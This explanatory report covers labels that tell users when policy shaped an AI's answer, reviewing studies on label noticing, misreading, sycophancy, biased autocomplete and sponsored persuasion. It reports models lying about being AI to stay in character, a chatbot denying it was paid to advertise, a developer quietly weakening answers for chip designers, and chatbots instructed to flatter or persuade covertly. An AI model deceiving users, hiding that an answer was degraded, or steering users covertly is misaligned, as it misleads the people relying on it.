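A label can appear only if a person or a piece of software has information about whether policy influenced the answer. Where that information is held depends on how the policy works.

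| How the policy changes the answer | Where the information is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier diverts or blocks the request | In a log outside the model | The developer or deployer doesn't show it |
| The prompt contains an instruction | In the prompt, which the model reads | The instruction may also forbid the model to mention it |
| Training has taught the model a rule | In the developer's training records and published rules | No log shows which answers the rule changed |
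| The developer alters the model while it is answering | In the developer's systems | The model may be unable to detect the change |
| The training data reflects censorship | Possibly nowhere | Only comparisons between many answers reveal it |

A classifier's decision is the easiest kind of policy influence to label because it is a recorded event. Ordinary software can turn it into a notice without relying on the model's honesty or self-knowledge, which is why Anthropic could promise to show every fallback. Safe-completions, the partial answers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, are much harder to label. The model has learned to stay general about dangerous subjects, so it produces a restricted answer in the same way as any other. If asked whether a rule shaped its answer, the model may give a plausible reply, but nobody can check that reply against a log.

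Self-reports do have the practical advantage of not depending on the interface. *Disclosure By Design*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that deployers can leave labels out and that phone calls have no screen to show them on. Users also get used to labels and stop looking at them. The study therefore recommends that a model say plainly that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. It may still play a character, such as a maths tutor or a girlfriend, because an AI can perform these roles, but it should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

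Most text models disclose that they are AI by default, but do so much less often when they have to play a human. The researchers used about 7,000 text conversations and 42,000 test cases with voice models, and varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before the user arrives. They counted only an explicit acknowledgement as disclosure, so an evasive reply was a failure. Disclosure almost disappeared under the most hostile prompts, which ordered the model never to admit to being an AI. It also varied considerably between companies, and between text and voice.

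The human-character condition is the more worrying one for policy labels. A prompt to play a woman called Jane didn't tell models to lie about being an AI, but many lied anyway to stay in character. A deployer who wanted a cheerful salesperson for water filters could get the same result without asking for concealment. To report a policy's influence, a model would also have to work out what it would have answered without the policy.

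A developer can reduce the dependence on prompts by training the model further or by adding a classifier that detects the question and corrects the reply. With a classifier, the label again depends on software outside the language model, and this approach would work for a policy only if that software had a record of the policy.

### What developers and governments require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they want their models to decline requests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to refuse in a few sentences, say that it can't help, avoid preaching and acknowledge that it may have misunderstood the user. OpenAI also bans lying by omission, which is another reason for the assistant to tell users when it is declining, although it may protect a deployer's confidential instructions, as the first section described.

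Anthropic is stricter about partial help. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and conduct it wants from the model. The constitution requires Claude to say when it is declining, though not always why. Claude must not present a watered-down result as a full one, which Anthropic classes as a form of dishonesty. Businesses that deploy Claude can restrict what it does, but it should still tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

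Fable 5's hidden safeguard is hard to reconcile with Claude's constitution. Claude would have broken the constitution if it had decided on its own to give chip designers worse answers without saying so. Anthropic could reply that the rule governs Claude's choices, and that here the company had changed the model from outside. That distinction matters for judging the model's character, but either way the user gets the same weakened answer and isn't told. Rules about a model's honesty protect users only if the developer's other systems follow them too.

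Legal disclosure duties mostly cover facts other than policy influence. The European Union's AI Act and California's BOT Act require certain AI systems to identify themselves as AI, but users can't learn from that disclosure whether a policy changed the answer they are reading.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on language models bought by federal agencies. Under its principle of "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can therefore disclose such judgments instead of removing them. It can do this by revealing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or other documents, and normally need not hand over the model's weights,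 the numbers that make up the trained system.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask about training, filters and changes made by other companies in the supply chain. An agency can use these documents to decide whether to buy a model, and perhaps to warn its staff about the model's general tendencies, but the documents don't identify the answers that a rule has changed. For example, Anthropic described its hidden safeguard in a system card from the first day, but a chip designer who read the whole card still would not have known which answers to doubt.

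## Whether users notice labels and what they take them to mean

Users may overlook even a correctly placed label, or misunderstand it and be misled. Studies of adverts, disclaimers, state media and AI-generated images have found both problems.

### Labels that people miss

The best evidence from a working chatbot comes from *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). Its 179 participants spent about half an hour using an assistant for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. They believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. About a third used an ordinary chatbot, and another third used one that added product recommendations to its answers without labelling them. The remaining 58 people saw similar adverts, but each answer containing one had a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. The link opened a pop-up that listed the advertised products and the reason the user was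 seeing them.

Of these 58 people, 29 neither noticed nor clicked the link, and only four clicked it. In their own summary of the study, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) also report that half the participants missed the advertising language. That figure covers only the group with the label, since the others had no label to notice. The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average, so most people had several chances to see the link.

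The products were easier to spot. Between 67% and 88% of participants who received adverts noticed products or brands, depending on the model and on whether the adverts were labelled, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertising links for references, which made the chatbot seem *more* credible. A policy-influenced answer may give users even fewer clues. If the water-filter seller's chatbot leaves out the free bottled water, only the label can alert users, because the answer contains no brand name that might make them suspicious.

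Participants who became suspicious tended to question the chatbot. About 18 people asked it about the adverts, far more than clicked the link, and many told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. This tendency to ask strengthens the case for training models to answer such questions truthfully, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends when users ask whether they are talking to an AI.

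The study tested only one label design, modelled on Google's labels for search adverts, and relied on what people remembered afterwards, so some may have seen the link and forgotten it. On most standard tests, the chatbot with adverts scored close to the ordinary version. Missing the label therefore mattered mainly for the product recommendations and much less for the rest of the answer.

Even users who notice a label may not trust the answer any less. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, asked 508 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a chatbot conversation on the subject. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. They rated the chatbot about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as people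 who saw no disclaimer. They rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources, so many had apparently not taken in the disclaimer. But the result was much the same among the 45% who passed. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been too general, or that the chat may have agreed with what people already believed. Participants' existing attitude to chatbots had a far larger effect on their ratings than the disclaimer did.

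Ignoring the disclaimer was harmless in this chat because the information was correct. Nobody saw the disclaimer on a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether it would have kept anyone from believing one.

Labels are harder to miss when there is little else to look at than when they appear beside several paragraphs of text. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at faces, some of which carried the words "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The labels drew attention within about a third of a second. People made more but shorter glances around labelled faces and spent no more time on them in total, which suggests that the label took some attention away from the face.

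### Labels on state-controlled media

Social media platforms have labelled the accounts of state-controlled news outlets for several years. Among well-studied labels, these are the most similar to a notice that a government's rules shaped an AI answer. But they identify who controls the source, not how that control affected a particular item. Facebook, for example, put its label on an outlet's posts, profiles and adverts, according to the updates in Gleicher (2020), *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*.

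YouTube labels videos from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with the words "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government." *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two experiments on this label, with 580 and 1,275 Americans. Some participants watched an RT video without the label, some watched it on YouTube with the label underneath, and some saw the same words on the screen for ten seconds before and after the video. A control group watched a film about birdwatching.

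In April 2020, when YouTube's label was a light grey box, 38% of those shown it reported noticing it. By July, YouTube had changed the box to blue, and 51% reported noticing it. The colour may not explain the whole increase, since the April and July experiments used different videos and different people. For the on-screen version of the label, the figures were 75% in April and 71% in July. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a version, so the on-screen placement must have made the label more noticeable.

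Even people who noticed a label did not always learn from it. In the July experiment, about 59 in 100 viewers who saw no label did not know that the Russian government funded RT. YouTube's label lowered this number by about 10, and the on-screen version lowered it by about 23.

The effect on opinions followed a similar pattern. The July video accused "elite" American media of inventing stories about Russian interference in elections. Viewers who saw it without a label trusted outlets such as CNN and NBC 5% less than the control group. The loss of trust was smaller with YouTube's label and disappeared with the on-screen version. Nassetta and Gross conclude that a label works only if people notice it and absorb the information. That is probably right, but the on-screen version also warned viewers before the video began, which may itself have helped.

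A later experiment found no benefit from a less visible label. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, showed 2,555 Americans 16 tweets each, including six from *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet that few participants had heard of. Some people saw these six with Twitter's tag, small grey text under the account name that read "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or just "State-affiliated media". Between 15% and 31% of them later recalled the tag correctly, while 11% of the group that saw no tags mistakenly remembered one.

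People rated the accuracy of the false *Global Times* tweets about the same with a tag (1.96 on a scale from 1 to 4) as without one (1.92). Twitter's fact-check label, which was larger, blue and directly below the tweet, lowered the rating to 1.73. Participants missed the tags even though they had read the tweets, since 84% could pick out a tweet they had seen from a list.

| Label | Appearance | Share who noticed or recalled it |
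|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advert (*Ads that Talk Back*) | Blue link in the corner of the answer | About half |
| YouTube, April 2020 (Nassetta and Gross) | Grey box under the video | 38% |
| YouTube, July 2020 (Nassetta and Gross) | Blue box under the video | 51% |
| On-screen version (Nassetta and Gross) | Ten seconds before and after the video | 71–75% |
| Twitter state-media tag (Betzer and colleagues) | Small grey text under the account name | 15–31% |
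| Twitter fact-check (Betzer and colleagues) | Blue text below the tweet | 52% |

These figures come from different questions, so small gaps between them mean little. Greater visibility probably explains only part of the fact-check's success. The fact-check also stated that the tweet was false, whereas the state-media tag left readers to work out what state ownership implied.

Readers may interpret a state-media label differently depending on their opinion of the state it names. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2023) combined two experiments with data on real Facebook activity and found that labels reduced engagement with posts only if users noticed the label and had a negative view of the country. Labeled posts from Russian and Chinese outlets got less engagement, but a label naming a well-liked country such as Canada might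 increase it. Training people to look for the label made more of them notice it.

Betzer and colleagues found a similar split within their American sample. A third of participants said beforehand that they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately. Among them, the Chinese and Serbian tags raised belief in false tweets by about 0.12 points on the four-point scale. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but some participants may well have taken "state-affiliated" as a mark of authority. Similarly, a notice that Chinese law restricted a chatbot's answer could reassure users who trust the Chinese government and alarm those who don't, although both groups would be missing the same facts.

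### How a statement about origin becomes a verdict on truth

The label "AI-generated" describes a picture's origin, not whether the claim beside it is true, since real and AI-generated images can each accompany true or false claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested whether people distinguish between the two in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

In an April 2025 experiment, 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States viewed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. The claims were true or false and the pictures were human-made or AI-generated, with six posts for each combination. Participants answered yes or no to questions such as whether a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture and nowhere else. In a third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled,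 with the label either missing from an AI picture or attached to a human-made one.

This design distinguishes people reading carefully from people relying on the label. If labels made people think harder about a claim, they should have become better at judging both true and false claims. If people took the label to mean "false", they should have become better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures and worse at accepting true ones.

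The researchers found the second pattern. People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, but labels also made them less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′, a measure of this ability that is zero for someone who is guessing, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels. These values correspond to roughly 0.61 and 0.63 on the AUROC scale from the first section. Labels had no effect on how confident people were in their judgments.

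These effects are small, and the set-up may have encouraged the misreading. The instructions asked participants to identify false claims and, in the two groups with labels, mentioned a system for marking AI images, so people may have assumed the labels were meant to help them spot false claims. It may also be reasonable to infer that a claim is false from an "AI-generated" label on real social media, if people often use generated images to deceive. In the experiment, exactly half the claims with AI images were true, so this inference was useless and participants who relied on it would have done worse.

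Participants relied on the labels despite doubting them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought some AI images had no label, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The questions were leading, but people evidently did not regard the system as reliable. They relied on it anyway because they had no way to identify the mistakes. Mitrevska and colleagues also argue that if a generated face looks just like a photograph, the viewer has little basis for rejecting a wrong label. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because they can't see the answer the model would have given without the policy.

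### What "limited by policy" could mean

Suppose an assistant's answer about a solvent is accurate but leaves out the toxic dose, and carries the notice "This answer was limited by policy". The user should still rely on the advice and look up the dose elsewhere, but the notice could be read in at least four other ways.

| The user takes the label to mean | What they may conclude | What they may do |
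|---|---|---|
| False | The advice about solvents is wrong | Reject sound information |
| Dangerous | The water must be very harmful, or the question was improper | Panic, or stop asking |
| Censored | Somebody is hiding how bad the leak is | Turn to whoever promises the hidden facts |
| Approved | An expert has checked the answer | Accept it and look no further |

No experiment has tested which of these readings is most common, but research on other labels makes some of them plausible. The image study supports the first, because if people treat "AI-generated" as a judgment about whether something is true, they could easily do the same with "limited by policy", which sounds more like a criticism.

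The "censored" reading fits what participants told Höltervennhoff and colleagues in discussions before the main experiment. Half of the 18 participants worried about the power that labelling would give to a platform or an authority, and suspected that companies might use it to push their own agenda. Their suspicion was of whoever attaches the labels, but a policy label invites it more directly because it marks an answer as one the company has interfered with. The suspicion is sometimes correct, and would fit DeepSeek's answers about Zhang Zhan, for instance, much better than a rule about toxic doses.

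Some users might take a policy label to mean that the answer has been approved, because "policy" can suggest a review by responsible people. A hospital's patients, for example, might well be reassured to learn that its chatbot follows hospital policy. The people who trusted state media more when they saw the tag appear to have made a similar inference, as do those who mistook advertising links for references.

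The "dangerous" reading has the least supporting evidence. Users may read a label this way because many of the rules they know about are safety rules, and a rule that blocks information about a chemical implies that the chemical can do harm. The solvent can do harm, but users can't tell from the rule how much of it is in the tap water.

Some of these readings raise users' trust in the answer and others lower it, so an experiment could find that a label has no effect on average trust even though it changed many people's minds. Neither change would necessarily make users' trust better calibrated. Researchers who test policy labels should therefore ask people what they think the label means as well as how much they trust the answer.

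### What the absence of a label conveys

When some items carry labels, people may also draw conclusions from items that don't. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They pointed out that a headline without a warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have found it to be true or may never have looked at it.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The researchers also asked some participants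 what the absence of a warning meant, and 21.5% replied that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Three-quarters of the false headlines carried a more visible label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In one group, three-quarters of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp.

| | Would consider sharing |
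|---|---|
| False headlines, no labels anywhere | 29.8% |
| False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | 16.1% |
| False headlines left unmarked while others had the stamp | 36.2% |
| True headlines, no labels anywhere | 40.9% |
| True headlines left unmarked while false ones had the stamp | 44.5% |

It was partly sensible for readers to trust unmarked headlines more. Half of the headlines were true, but when most of the false ones were stamped, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines (80%) were true. When true headlines were stamped too, only four true and four false headlines remained unmarked, so the share fell back to 50%. The implied truth effect also disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than when there were no labels. This is good evidence that readers were reasoning about why a stamp was missing. When only false headlines were stamped, that reasoning also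 benefited the false headlines that had no stamp.

Whether labels do more good than harm depends on what share of false items are labeled. In the second experiment, labeling a false headline cut sharing of it by 13.7 percentage points, while leaving one unlabeled raised sharing by 6.4. If these effects stayed the same regardless of how many headlines were labeled, labels would increase the total sharing of false headlines whenever fewer than about a third of them were labeled. The true threshold is probably lower, because readers have less reason to trust unlabeled items when labels are rare. But coverage is a serious problem for policy labels, because developers have no log of which answers were changed by trained rules.

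Evidence is mixed on whether labels that don't concern truth make people trust unlabelled content more. In the image study, people who saw labels on AI pictures became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines for this effect and did not find it. The labels lowered trust in the headlines that carried them, including true ones and ones written by people, but did not raise trust in the others.

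The difference between pictures and text may explain this. A photograph can serve as evidence that something happened, so a viewer who thinks a picture is genuine has some reason to believe the claim beside it. Learning that a person wrote a headline provides much less support, because everyone knows people write false headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that AI labels may distract people from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. Spillovers may also be hard to detect. In the first headline experiment, the effect was only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, and establishing it took more than 5,000 participants.

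People must also notice labels before they can infer anything from a missing one. Betzer and colleagues found no implied truth effect from state-media tags, which is unsurprising, since few participants could recall seeing one. Making labels more visible may therefore increase both their benefit where they appear and the harm where they are missing.

Users can safely draw different conclusions from a missing policy label depending on the kind of policy. Someone using Claude's own apps who sees no fallback notice can reasonably assume that the model they chose wrote the answer, but the answer may still be incomplete because a trained rule shortened it. For the same reason, a developer could honestly offer the equivalent of a "TRUE" stamp, confirming that a policy didn't affect the answer, only for policies enforced by classifiers.

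## Labels that lower trust but leave the influence intact

A user can notice a label, understand it and trust the assistant less, yet still adopt the opinion or choose the product that the assistant was promoting. Researchers have found something like this with flattering chatbots, biased writing tools and sponsored recommendations. How much these findings matter depends on how precisely each experiment measured the influence, and on whether the advice was bad enough that users should have given it less weight.

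### Trusting a flatterer less

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues recruited people who had been in a real dispute, for example because they had excluded someone or interfered in another person's business. Participants discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one.

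Some participants saw no banner, while the others saw one above the chat throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers, measured in standard deviations (*d*), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

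| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

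The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These changes were small. About 53 to 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a warning, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither warning significantly changed people's belief that they had been in the right or their willingness to apologise and make amends.

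Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would accept a null result only if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. By this rule, the strongest banner did not make people meaningfully more willing to make amends, since the interval's upper limit is 0.09. But the data are compatible with either warning reducing people's belief that they were right by about 0.2, so those two results are inconclusive. The milder warning's effect on willingness to make amends is also narrowly inconclusive.

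The estimated effects on belief (0.08 and 0.09) are also not much smaller than the effect on perceived objectivity (0.11). Only the effect on perceived objectivity is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the warnings affected perceptions more than beliefs. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had little effect on either, and that a drop in trust is poor evidence of an equal drop in influence.

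The experiment also doesn't show how much influence there was to remove, because no participants talked to a balanced chatbot. For that comparison it relies on earlier work, including *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that people were significantly less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic model than to a non-sycophantic one. A chatbot that sides with everybody provides no evidence about who was right, so an ideal user who knew this would return to what they believed before the conversation. The researchers asked about that belief only after the conversation. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had nothing to correct.

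The same may be true in politics. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

Ordinary chatbots are less extreme than the one in this experiment, and their sycophancy doesn't necessarily make their advice harmful. The standard model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it improved people's average accuracy on questions with an objectively correct answer. A warning that such a model may agree with users when they are wrong would be true, but a user who then ignored its advice would probably do worse.

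### Opinions that people write themselves

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied the influence of autocomplete on people writing essays. This influence is less obvious because the writer isn't asking for advice and may think of the tool as a way to type faster.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some had a tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help. On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than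 the control group did. This was true even of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. They warned some participants about the AI tool's bias before the essay and told others immediately afterwards. Neither intervention reduced participants' shift toward the AI's position.

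Naaman said the warning was about bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. A warning about mistakes would be much less useful here, because the suggestions were one-sided but not necessarily false. In one example, a participant typed "In my view", and the tool continued with the argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

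This null result probably rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 people equally between a control group and three groups that used the tool (with no warning, a warning beforehand, or a debriefing afterward), and that individual shifts had a standard deviation of one point. The margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.17 points, or a third of a half-point shift. The experiment would very likely have detected a warning that removed most of the influence, but could easily have missed one that removed a fifth of it.

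It is also hard to decide how much of the shift users should have resisted. The question of the death penalty has no factually correct answer, and a person who hears a good argument for the first time may reasonably change their mind. They should make some allowance for hearing only one side, but this was hard for participants, since about three-quarters considered the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". An experiment with a third tool that suggested arguments for both sides would show how much of the shift came from the imbalance.

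### Labels on sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people chose as well as what they thought. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, or a dollar if they preferred.

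| How participants shopped | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

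The share of people who picked a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some products and labeling each of those products "Sponsored" lowered that share by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. Since persuasion had added 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot, the labels may have removed none of this influence or as much as a third, with a best estimate of a sixth. They are unlikely to have removed half. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study was too small to settle whether labels have a modest effect. In addition, the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in a separate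 study in February, so the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

The detection score is the share of the products a participant named as favoured that were actually sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. In the unlabelled group, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which products the chatbot favoured. Labels roughly doubled the score, but it was still low even though the labels identified the sponsored products on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to how the chatbot was arguing.

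The chatbot's techniques make this plausible. It described sponsored books at greater length and more warmly, but the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice was attaching caveats and warnings to the other books, and the next strongest was describing those books flatly. The models chose these techniques themselves, so the link may not be causal. If it is, much of the steering took place in the descriptions of the other books, which had no label. In some labelled conversations, the model also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

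After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one with labels. Participants who saw labels already knew which books were sponsored, so something else in the debriefing must have changed their minds, perhaps the news that the study was about manipulation.

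Following the chatbot's recommendations did participants little obvious harm. The chatbot searched for the five books that best matched a request, and one of these, picked at random, was sponsored. A sponsored book was therefore as good a match, on average, as the other four, although it may not have been the one the reader would have liked most. Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. They had good reason to discount the chatbot's enthusiasm, but they lost little by not doing so. A buyer could lose far more with a water filter, because the seller's product may cost more and work less well than the alternatives the chatbot plays down.

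### When no discount was due

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested a label that disclosed only a message's author, whereas the label in the books experiment disclosed a motive. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a short message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

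*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a preprint, found no gap between trust and influence, because the AI label did not significantly change how much a message raised support for a policy or how accurate people thought the message was. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. Average accuracy ratings were 63.5 with the AI label and 63.9 with no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it.

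This null result is much more precise than the ones for sycophancy or sponsored books. The confidence interval excludes any reduction larger than 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. Leaving out people who didn't believe the label barely changed the result.

Without a label, only 31% of participants here thought that AI had written the message, so the label gave most people new information, and they evidently didn't consider it a reason to be less persuaded. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain this result, although it may explain why the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested changed nothing, since nearly everyone in their study may have already known they were talking to a chatbot. The word "expert" in the label here may have offset some distrust of AI, and a label reading only "AI-generated" might have made the message less persuasive.

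Readers who ignored the label were right to do so, since the researchers had checked the messages. A label that made people doubt these messages would have over-corrected. The experiment can't show whether the label would have protected anyone from a wrong message, though critics of AI labels sometimes cite results like this as evidence that labels don't work.

### Warnings that did reduce persuasion

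Other warnings have had large effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or another political topic. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half.

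The table shows each label's effect as a percentage of the influence that researchers measured without the label. The percentages in all but the first row are approximate because they come from dividing the published effects by that influence.

| Label | Change in influence | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that AI can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | −48% | −60% to −37% |
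| Card quoting the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | −54% | −73% to −35% |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | −17% | −36% to +3% |
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 0% | −16% to +17% |
| "Expert AI" label on a message (Gallegos and colleagues) | +1% | −19% to +21% |

The last two rows are good evidence that labels identifying AI don't meaningfully reduce persuasion. The range for sponsorship labels barely overlaps with the ranges for the two political warnings, so the difference between sponsorship labels and political warnings is probably real. The sycophancy experiment isn't in the table because it didn't measure the influence that a warning could have removed.

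Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI, which seems to be the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophancy. But Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot they had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. A well-calibrated user could easily become suspicious of one persuasive conversation without changing their general opinion of the technology. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about the chatbot itself, people who had seen its instructions rated it colder and more manipulative, and were also less persuaded by it. So trust and influence can fall together, as they did when this label disclosed an intention to persuade people about politics.

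Orchinik and Rand note that their topics usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so it isn't clear that warned participants ended up with better opinions. They recommend testing whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

### Why people might correct too little

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy influences people through feelings that warnings don't change. They found that neither explicit warning changed how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. This explanation fits the results but doesn't establish the cause, because the researchers never varied warmth separately from agreement. A better test would compare a warm chatbot that challenges the user with a cold one that agrees. The explanation also does little to account for the influence of autocomplete, which affected people without any conversation.

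For autocomplete, the leading explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. According to Williams-Ceci, people may adjust their opinion to match the essay, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or find the tool's arguments easier to recall. Each would help explain why a debriefing failed, since people had already written the essay by then. People who accepted no suggestions shifted too, so inserting the AI's exact words can't be essential, although these people may have borrowed its ideas. Orchinik and Rand's participants also wrote during their conversations and still benefited from a warning, but most of them were talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, so they had less reason to write its arguments themselves.

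Another possibility is that people think warnings are about somebody else. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and it would explain the autocomplete users who denied that the tool had influenced them. If it were the main problem, a warning about the user's own conversation should work much better than a general one. Orchinik and Rand tested this by telling some participants which position the chatbot would argue for. The specific warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2. Both estimates are imprecise, and the chatbot's position must have become obvious within a few messages even without the specific warning. The third-person effect may be stronger for flattery, because users who heed a warning about it have to accept that they in particular might be wrong.

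People may also accept that a warning applies to them but not know how much to discount the advice. This seems to happen with human advisers, as in experiments where people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from someone who had disclosed a conflict of interest. The "Sponsored" labels didn't show readers how the chatbot would have described the books without a sponsor. But the general political warning didn't indicate the size or direction of the bias either, and it halved persuasion.

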